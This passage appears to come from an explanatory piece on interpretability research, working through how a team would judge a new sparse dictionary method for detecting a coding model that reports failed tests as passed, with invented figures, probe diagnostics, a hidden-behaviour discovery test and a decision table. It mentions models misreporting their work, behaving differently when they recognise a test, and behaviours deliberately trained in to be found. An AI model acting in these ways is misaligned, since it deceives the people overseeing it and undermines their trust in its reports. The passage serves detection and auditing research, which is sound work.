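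Hindsight also makes past decisions look easier than they were. Google DeepMind wishes it had tested SAEs on useful tasks earlier, but it notes that before 2025, models were rarely seen changing their behaviour because they recognised a test, so its best example of a useful task was unavailable in 2024. Fair criticism has to rest on tests that people could have run at the time, such as comparing an SAE classifier with a linear probe.

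### A worked decision

Suppose a team develops a new dictionary method for a coding model that sometimes reports that its tests passed when they failed. The numbers in this example are invented. At the same sparsity, the new method leaves 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 20% for the old one. The team has 100 transcripts in which the model misreported its tests. At a fixed false-alarm rate, a classifier using 20 dictionary entries catches 71 of them with the old method and 72 with the new one. A linear probe on the raw activations catches 90.

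Reconstruction can improve this much without helping detection. If the signal for misreporting makes up 0.1% of the variance, the 5-point improvement is fifty times the size of the signal, and the new dictionary could still discard all of it.

The team should check the null result before explaining it. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 13. With 1,000 transcripts of misreporting, the margin would be about 4 points either way. The team should take some of the new transcripts from unfamiliar kinds of coding task and train each dictionary with several seeds.

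If detection still has not improved, the team can next look for where the signal is lost by training the same kind of linear probe on the raw activations, their reconstruction and the dictionary's full code.

- If the probe on the raw activations also fails on the larger test, the layer may not contain the signal, or the labels may be wrong. The experiment then says nothing about the dictionary.
- If that probe works but the one on the reconstruction fails, the dictionary is discarding the signal. Smith and colleagues found signs of this in their own SAEs.
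- If the probes on the reconstruction and the full code both work but the 20-entry classifier fails, the signal is present but spread over too many entries.

Either of the last two results identifies a specific fault, and the team can set a time limit, perhaps six weeks, for repairing it.

Dictionaries have looked more promising for discovering unknown behaviours than for detecting known ones, so the team should also test discovery. An outside group trains various hidden behaviours into copies of the model. Investigators then run 40 searches for them under the same time limit, 20 with the new dictionary and 20 with only prompts, probes and the model's written reasoning. If they succeed 16 times with the dictionary and 8 times without it, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. A result of 12 against 11 would be no evidence of an advantage.

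Before running any of this, the team should write down what it will do with each outcome.

| Result after the repair period | Decision |
|---|---|
| The dictionary classifier beats the linear probe on unfamiliar tasks, or matches it with far fewer labels | Persist with detection |
| Detection still trails, but investigators find clearly more hidden behaviours with the dictionary | Narrow the aim to discovery and stop claiming better detection |
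| Neither detection nor discovery improves on simple methods | Leave the method |
| The probe on the raw activations fails too | Postpone the decision and repair the test |

A team that wants complete understanding could reasonably object that better reconstruction is part of its goal, but it would then need a stricter test of that goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests a test in which the team writes an explanation of when each feature activates, replaces the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and checks whether the model still performs as well. If the new dictionary does better than the old one on this test, the team has a reason to continue that does not depend on detection. Otherwise, the lower reconstruction error has not yet brought more understanding.

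If the team stops using sparse dictionaries, it can still work on the same problem. The linear probe already detects 90% of the misreported tests, so the team could improve the probe instead. It could also publish its transcripts and hidden behaviours for anyone who later builds a better dictionary.
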